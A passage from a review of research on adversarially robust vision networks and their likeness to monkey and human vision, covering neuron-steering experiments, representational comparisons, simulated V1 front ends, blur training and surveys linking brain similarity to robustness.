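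Applied to the toy example, these results suggest that pooling probably gives some protection, because the sites' harmful directions must be at least partly separate. If all the sites had shared one harmful direction, nobody could have raised one site's response and left the others almost unchanged. But the directions aren't fully independent. When the researchers used the model to search for perturbations with no side effects at all, they found none that worked. Ten sites are also a tiny sample of IT, which has roughly ten million neurons.

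Gaziv and colleagues judged the perturbations to be nearly invisible and suggested that many different patterns of activity in IT may correspond to the same percept, which would fit the reply to the paradox. But they didn't measure what the monkeys perceived, so large changes in IT may have altered perception.

The model also predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed. The researchers ran the same procedure on a simulated monkey built from units of their network, for which the model should have been nearly ideal. Even with as many photographs as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was only a fifth of what the model had predicted. An attack through a fitted model can therefore fall far short of a white-box attack, even when the model and the target share a design.

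### Which networks steer neurons best?

Both monkey studies used robust networks as their models. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025) tested whether that choice matters. Prince, Wang and colleagues recorded from areas of IT that respond to faces and fitted two models to each site, one based on a standard ResNet-50 and one on a robust version. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

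They then used each model to make 11 versions of each of ten photographs, designed to raise or lower a site's response in regular steps. If the model is right about what the site responds to, the site's firing should follow those steps. The correlation between the intended and actual responses was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one, averaged over five sites. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network mostly changed the outlines of faces, while the standard one changed textures such as hair and fur. They also made controversial stimuli, for which one model predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust model's predictions were positively correlated with the neurons' responses.

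Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) describes a larger version with ten networks and five monkeys, covering V3 and V4 as well as IT. Robust versions of both ResNet and a vision transformer steered the neurons consistently, so the advantage isn't limited to one architecture.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model can predict a neuron's responses accurately but be poor at controlling them. Suppose a neuron responds only to a smooth feature S, such as the outline of a face. Across photographs, S has a standard deviation of 1, while a fine texture F has a standard deviation of only 0.05. A fitted model that predicts S + 2F instead of S makes a typical error of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so it predicts responses to photographs well. But the image change that raises the model's prediction fastest alters F twice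 as much as S. A step of size 1 in that direction raises S by 0.45 and F by 0.89, so the model predicts an increase of 2.24 when the neuron's response rises by only 0.45.

The mistaken weight on F causes little error during fitting because F hardly varies in photographs. It causes large errors once the search pushes F to values that no photograph contains. Wang and colleagues report that the networks that failed at steering tended to add fine patterns with little effect on neurons, but that some of these networks could still predict which images made with other networks would work. In the toy example, both models make the same prediction for an image that changes S but not F.

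Fine patterns also carry much of the information that makes standard networks vulnerable. The steering results are direct evidence that IT neurons respond less to these patterns than standard networks do. This supports the view that standard networks represent images differently from primates, and that adversarial training reduces the difference.

### A measure on which robust networks gain nothing

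Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, reached a less favourable conclusion about robust networks. Their method tests whether the same images are easy or hard for two systems to classify. For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, they find the direction in a system's representation that best separates the two. Each image's position along that direction is its decision variable. A car near the boundary between the categories is hard to tell from a boat. They then correlate the two systems' decision variables across the images of one category at a time, so that merely telling cars from boats does not raise the correlation. They also correct for noise in the recordings.

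The recordings came from V4 and IT in two monkeys, with about 100 neurons from each, and covered 3,200 images of objects in eight categories.

| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger collections, with the monkeys | 0.24 |
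| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more similar to one another but no more similar to the monkeys. Among the standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy resembled the monkeys less, with a correlation of −0.70.

The figure for the two monkeys is tentative because it comes from a single pair of animals and differs between brain areas, at 0.63 for V4 alone and 0.41 for IT alone. The monkeys also made no decisions during these recordings, so the decision variables describe what a well-chosen readout could do with the neurons' activity. The brain may read that activity differently. These doubts would affect the main result only if the networks were much closer to the monkeys.

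### Why the measures disagree

The steering experiments and the comparisons of decision variables test different things, so their results need not conflict. Suppose a monkey's decision variable for separating cars from boats is a feature m. A network represents both m and an unrelated feature n, which varies just as much, and its decision variable is m + 3n. The correlation between the two decision variables is then 1/√10, or about 0.32. But a model fitted to the monkey's neurons using the network's features can give n a weight of zero and still predict the neurons perfectly. It can also steer them, provided the network computes m from the same parts of the image as the monkey does.

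Fitting a network to neurons therefore shows whether it contains the features that the neurons respond to. Decision variable correlation also depends on which other features the network uses to tell objects apart. A robust network could have better versions of the monkey's features but combine them with features the monkey lacks. That would be consistent with the finding that people respond to perturbations made with robust networks but often disagree with those networks about clear pictures.

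The choice of images matters too. Steering tests images very close to particular photographs, where adversarial training constrains a network directly, while Qian and colleagues compared responses across thousands of different pictures. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 networks on unusual but non-adversarial images. The more robust networks tended to be more similar to higher visual areas, but only when the brain scans came from people viewing synthetic images rather than natural photographs. *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026) found a similar pattern in hearing, using sounds made so that a standard and a robust network predicted different brain responses. The robust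 network predicted the actual responses much better throughout the auditory cortex, an advantage that did not appear at all with natural sounds.

The studies may also have tested different kinds of network. Qian and colleagues took their robust networks from RobustBench, which ranks ImageNet networks by their resistance to ℓ∞ attacks, while Guo and colleagues used ℓ2-trained networks. Since ℓ∞-trained networks are worse at steering people's answers, they may also resemble monkey vision less. Running both tests on the same networks would show how much of the conflict comes from the measures, but nobody has done this yet.

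Even measures based only on answers can be misleading. Error consistency, a common one, measures how much two observers' patterns of right and wrong answers agree beyond chance. If one observer is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 70% of images, and chance alone would produce 58%. Their score can then be no higher than (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.29, however similar they are otherwise. Qian and colleagues traced part of the very low agreement earlier studies found between networks and people to such differences in accuracy.

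### Scanning people who look at adversarial images

Researchers can't normally put electrodes into healthy people, so they use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) scanned three people, including a member of the team, for *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*. The participants saw 40 photographs, a slightly perturbed version of each that AlexNet misclassified, and 40 fooling images that looked like noise but got the same AlexNet labels as the photographs. Each image appeared for two seconds.

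The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the pattern of distances among the 40 images of each kind. In all five areas they examined, from V1 to an object-selective area called LO, the perturbed images' pattern resembled the photographs' pattern more than the fooling images' pattern did, which matches what people see.

This result is unsurprising, because the perturbations were made for AlexNet and changed the pictures little. The experiment tests whether those perturbations transfer to the brain, not whether the brain has weaknesses of its own. The pattern of distances is also a coarse measure, since it can stay the same when every image shifts in the same direction.

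The results for AlexNet show the limits of this measure. In the first seven layers, the distances between perturbed images resembled those between the photographs at least as closely as the distances between fooling images did. The fooling images were the closer match only in the eighth layer, the output layer, as their labels would suggest. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a mismatch between AlexNet's representation and its answers that the brain doesn't share. A simpler explanation is that a perturbation can move each image far enough to change its label while leaving the overall arrangement of the images mostly intact. If so, similar distances in the brain don't show that its representation of each picture stayed the same.

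A sharper test would attack models of the scanned brain areas. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) prepared such attacks using existing scans of four people. They fitted 14 networks and a set of robust ones to areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The models predicted the scans about equally well. But an ℓ2 change of 5 to an image, which people couldn't detect in a pilot test, could shift some models' predictions much further than others'. Robust networks gave the steadiest predictions, and perturbations made using them also worked better on other models.

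The researchers took this steadiness as a sign that robust networks are closer to the brain. They reasoned that a change people can't see shouldn't alter the brain's response much. The monkey experiments cast doubt on that assumption, because IT sites responded to changes of size 1, which people could hardly detect. Each point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons, so it may well be steadier than a single site. McNeal and Ratan Murty made no new scans, and no one has yet viewed their perturbations in a scanner.

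## Does making a network more like human vision make it robust?

Adversarial training brings networks closer to human and monkey vision on some measures. Making a network more like human vision might also help it resist attacks without training on them. Researchers have tried changing the network's design, the pictures it learns from and the targets it learns to match. Many of these changes help networks recognise blurred or noisy pictures, but that is weak evidence that they resist white-box attacks, because an attacker can search for whatever weakness remains.

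### A simulated visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues began by measuring how well 30 convolutional networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in monkeys' V1. The networks that predicted these responses better also did better under weak white-box attacks, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

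To find out whether a better model of V1 would make a network more robust, they replaced the first block of a ResNet-50 with a fixed simulation of V1. They then trained the remaining layers on ImageNet in the ordinary way. The simulation has about 1.6 million units and works in three steps:

1. Each unit applies a Gabor filter, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades at its edges, so the unit responds to edges of a particular angle and scale. The researchers drew the filters' settings from measurements of real V1 neurons.
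2. Half of the units, modelled on "simple cells", replace negative results with zero. The other half, modelled on "complex cells", combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so they respond to a striped pattern wherever its light and dark bars fall.
3. Every unit adds random noise with a variance equal to its response, because the number of spikes from a real neuron varies in roughly this way each time an animal sees the same image.

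A unit with a response of m therefore passes on m + √m · z, where z is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The researchers set the average response to an image at 0.324 spikes, the average for real neurons over 25 milliseconds. At that average, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, larger than the response, so later layers have to combine many units to get a usable signal. The noise stays on after training.

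The table compares this network with three other versions of ResNet-50. The last column averages six attacks that use three different norms.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Damaged pictures | White-box attacks, small budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Simulated V1 in front | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| Trained on noisy and restyled pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |
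| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |

The network with the simulated V1 was nearly as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained one, and it lost much less accuracy on clean images. But the two ℓ∞ budgets were only 1/1020 and 1/255, a sixteenth and a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The smaller one is a quarter of a brightness level, too little for an ordinary image file to record. The two networks' accuracies under attack were also close because the adversarially trained network started with lower clean accuracy. It kept 84% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 71% for the network with the simulated V1 and 22% for the standard one. At the usual budget, attacks reduced the accuracy of the network with the simulated V1 almost to chance.

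### How much came from the noise

When Dapello and colleagues retrained the network without the noise, its accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, most of the 34.7 points that the simulation had added. Its accuracy on clean and damaged pictures rose slightly. Drawing the filters' settings from a uniform distribution, instead of from measurements of real neurons, made no clear difference to accuracy under attack.

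However, adding the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the total improvement, averaged over attacks and damaged pictures. The noise also did more than confuse the attacker, because the network kept over half of its added robustness when the researchers turned the noise off after training. The later layers must have learned to rely on patterns that survive noise.

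The simulation predicted V1 responses almost equally well with and without noise, but the version with noise was much harder to attack. The measure of likeness that inspired the design therefore didn't capture the source of this extra robustness, which weakens the original argument that likeness to biological vision makes a network robust.

Random noise can mask the gradient, so the researchers averaged ten gradient samples at each step of the attack. They also confirmed that larger perturbations eventually reduced accuracy to zero. Some reviewers for NeurIPS, which published the work, still had concerns about how the team had assessed robustness.

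In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2022) tested the simulated V1, followed by a small three-layer network, on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They compared it with a wavelet transform, which also breaks an image into patterns at several scales but uses filters derived from mathematics rather than from measurements of neurons.

| Front end | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
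|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1, neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Simulated V1, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets, plain noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training instead | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The lower score in each row is the better estimate of robustness. AutoAttack fooled the noisy networks less often than PGD did, probably because its standard version isn't designed for networks whose outputs vary randomly. The wavelets with plain noise did much better than the simulated V1 on the lower scores, though their clean accuracy was lower. With less noise, the wavelets still scored 20.7% under PGD, with a clean accuracy of 56.3%. The advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on copying the details of a monkey's neurons. The networks were small and the images tiny, so the scores don't carry over directly to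 ImageNet.

Later work on simulated early vision has focused on damaged pictures. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a simulated retina that adjusts for local brightness and compares the centre of each small region with its surroundings. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the simulated V1 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on damaged pictures by 10.3% of its original value, the simulated retina by 12.7%, and the two together by 18.1%. The details of real neurons seem to matter. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), choosing the filters' settings uniformly, instead of matching them to real V1 neurons, cut robustness to damage by 8.72% in relative terms.

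A realistic first stage doesn't guarantee that later stages resemble human vision either. Harrington and colleagues found that in a network with a simulated V1, the paths that represent a changing scene became more curved again in the later layers. Adversarial training made such paths straighter, as they are in human perception. The simulated V1 had made networks somewhat robust, so a network can gain some robustness without this human-like property.

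### Learning from bad pictures

People rarely see the world as sharply as a typical ImageNet photograph shows it. Objects look blurred when they are away from the centre of gaze or out of focus. Tong and Jang (2026), in *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, propose that people become robust by learning from such conditions, so networks trained under similar conditions should become more robust and more like people. They suggest that blur in particular teaches people to rely on an object's overall shape rather than local texture.

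Jang and Tong (2024) had already found some support for this in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*. They trained convolutional networks on a mixture of clear and blurred images. These networks predicted neural responses to objects better than standard networks did, relied more on shape, and performed better under several kinds of visual noise.

In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) compared the effects of training networks on different kinds of damaged images. They first showed people pictures that began extremely blurred or noisy and gradually became clearer. Twenty people per condition tried to name the object as early as possible, which gave a threshold for how much blur or noise they could tolerate. The researchers also measured thresholds for AlexNet and another convolutional network, VGG-19. Training on blur helped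 the networks with both blur and noise. Training on noise helped greatly with noise and a little with blur, while training on simulated snow, fog and rain helped less. Every kind of damage brought the networks' thresholds closer to people's, and noise brought them closest. Networks trained on milder noise were much less robust than those trained on severe noise.

None of these thresholds measures resistance to an attacker. A network can become much more accurate on damaged pictures while barely improving under attack, as did the ResNet-50 trained on noisy and restyled pictures that Dapello and colleagues used as a comparison. Its training raised accuracy on damaged pictures from 38.8% to 52.6%, but accuracy under white-box attack only from 16.4% to 17.3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 52.3% but lowered accuracy on damaged pictures to 32.3%.

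A plausible reason for the difference is that blurred training pictures force a network to learn features that work without fine detail, but fine detail still predicts the label in the clear pictures. The network can therefore learn both kinds of feature and keep using texture whenever a picture is sharp. An attacker can then still fool it by altering the texture of a sharp photograph.

Some researchers also train networks on blurred images first and add finer detail gradually, because a baby's vision starts out blurred and sharpens with age. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lu and colleagues (2025) used a training programme based on human development to reach a competitive shape bias, the tendency to classify by shape when shape and texture conflict. However, a stronger shape bias doesn't ensure resistance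 to attack. The ResNet-50's training included restyled pictures, which are meant to make networks rely on shape, but the network gained almost no resistance to attack.

### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is, in cycles of light and dark across an image. Broad shading has a low frequency and fur has a high one. If networks rely on frequencies that people ignore, an attacker could alter those frequencies to change a network's answer without affecting a person's.

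Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), measured which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks use. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 20%, and added noise at one of four strengths in one of seven frequency bands. People had unlimited time to choose among 16 categories. The researchers then found how much noise in each band reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band greatly reduces accuracy, the person or network must rely on information in that band.

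People relied on a channel only one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Earlier experiments had found a similar channel for recognising letters. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 5.98 octaves wide. A channel of 5.98 octaves covers a 63-fold range of frequencies, so noise too coarse or too fine to affect people can mislead the network.

In a series of ResNet-50s that differed only in the training budget, stronger adversarial training made the network more robust but also widened this channel, though one would expect it to narrow. The channel's width, centre and sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the variation in robust accuracy among these networks. Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust. That remains possible, but in their comparison the more robust networks were less like people in channel width.

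Wolff and colleagues removed part of the mismatch much more simply, by blurring pictures before showing them to networks that had already been trained. They used a benchmark of damaged or altered pictures that people had seen for 200 milliseconds, and measured each network's error consistency with people, or how far their mistakes coincide beyond chance. Blurring raised a large CLIP network's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96, the same as in people.

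The blur lowered the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as human accuracy. Observers can reach higher error consistency when their accuracies are equal than when they differ, but this explains little of the gain. By a rough calculation from the overall averages, accuracies of 78% and 72% would allow an error consistency of up to 0.84, well above the 0.28 the network scored before the blur.

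The most effective blur closely matched how human sensitivity falls as patterns get finer when people see an image for 200 milliseconds. A filter designed by an optimisation program also kept mainly low frequencies and raised the score only to 0.38. There was no separate set of images to test that filter on, so it may partly fit quirks of the benchmark. Still, filtering the images removed some of the disagreement without changing the network's weights, which supports Firestone's point that people and networks can behave differently because they receive different input.

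The same filter is unlikely to stop a white-box attack, because the attacker can compute the gradient through the blur. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is 3c + 4t, where c measures coarse shape and t fine texture, and a photograph has c = 1 and t = 0.1. The score is 3.4, and the smallest ℓ2 change that brings it to zero has size 3.4/5 = 0.68. If a filter removes t completely, the score is 3c and the attacker needs a larger change, of size 1, but can still succeed by changing coarse patterns.

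A more direct test, using the simulated V1, suggests that ignoring fine detail doesn't make a network robust to attacks. When Dapello and colleagues removed the simulated V1's high-frequency filters and retrained the network, accuracy on damaged pictures rose by 1.9 points, but accuracy under white-box attack fell by 3.8 points.

### What scale has done

Larger networks and training sets have greatly improved robustness to ordinary damage, and Wolff and colleagues note that some networks now outperform people on certain kinds of damaged pictures. But the networks' agreement with people has not improved as much. On Wolff and colleagues' benchmark, a transformer with 22 billion parameters was right 80% of the time and people 72%, but its error consistency with people was only 0.26.

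*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same collection of human answers. It grouped the pictures by how hard people found them, since equal amounts of blur and noise may not be equally difficult. Networks trained on both pictures and language matched human errors most consistently, but no network came close to matching people as well as people matched each other.

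Scale may affect white-box attacks differently. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Feng, Linsley and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer, and whether it alters the parts of the picture that people use to recognise the object. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tolerated larger perturbations, but those perturbations overlapped less with the parts people use. The study compared networks by accuracy, which usually rises with scale but also depends on design and training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The more tolerant networks may also still be fooled by perturbations of the size normally used in attacks.

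### Training on human and neural data

A more direct approach, called harmonization, is to train a network to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. Researchers map the parts of each picture that people use to recognise the object, then penalise the network during training if the pixels that most affect its answer lie elsewhere. Feng and colleagues found that harmonized networks tolerated larger perturbations, and that the perturbations that fooled them were more closely tied to features people use. Adversarial training had both effects too but, unlike harmonization, it lowered ImageNet accuracy.

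This is among the better evidence that making a network more like people can make it somewhat more robust, because the training target came from people and not from an attack. But a map of important regions specifies only where a network's answer should be sensitive to changes, without limiting how sensitive it may be. An attacker might still succeed by slightly changing the dog's face instead of the background.

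Other researchers have used neural recordings from animals. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes a network that learned to classify ImageNet pictures and predict responses in macaque V1 at the same time. It relied more on the important regions of the image and less on noise. Dapello and colleagues cite an earlier study by Li and colleagues, who pushed a network's representations towards those of mouse V1. On small grey versions of CIFAR images, this made the network more robust to both noise and white-box attacks. Dapello and colleagues point out that such training doesn't reveal which property of the neurons helps, whereas researchers can remove the parts of a simulated V1 one at a time to test their effects.

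### Are human-like networks harder to attack?

If likeness to human vision generally made networks robust, the most human-like existing networks should be the hardest to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this on 118 networks in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They used 106 measures from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that compare networks with primate vision, and attacked each network with AutoAttack. Average likeness to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, and average likeness to human behaviour at most 7.1%. Average performance on engineering tests, such as recognising damaged pictures, explained up to 27%.

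In a later version of the survey, Hoak and colleagues expanded the set to 144 networks and used 105 of the measures. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average explained.

| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to neural recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Likeness to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

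The relationship was weak and almost vanished as the attacks became stronger, though even the largest perturbations allowed were only a quarter of the usual size for ImageNet. The researchers kept the perturbations small because standard networks would otherwise all score close to zero, leaving little variation to explain.

Some individual measures predicted robustness better than the averages did. At the largest budget, the best neural predictor was how well a network matched responses to natural textures in V2, the area after V1. Networks that classified by shape rather than texture also tended to be more robust. Hoak and colleagues call such measures strong predictors, but their chart's scale runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 explains just 16% of the variation. With 105 measures, about five would pass the usual significance test at each budget by chance.

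The survey left out all seven networks with a simulated V1 because AutoAttack couldn't run properly on them. Hoak and colleagues suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated these networks' robustness. The warning is reasonable, but AutoAttack's failure to run properly doesn't show that the networks weren't robust. Dapello and colleagues had also adapted their own attack to the noise in the simulated V1.

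When Hoak and colleagues arranged the networks by their scores on all the measures, the robust ones formed a tight group, while the vulnerable ones were scattered. They infer that a particular kind of similarity to human vision leads to robustness. But some of the networks were adversarially trained, which could have produced both the robustness and the shared profile of scores. Repeating the analysis without those networks would test this explanation. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical networks to match humans on one measure at a time, then attack each network at the usual perturbation limits.
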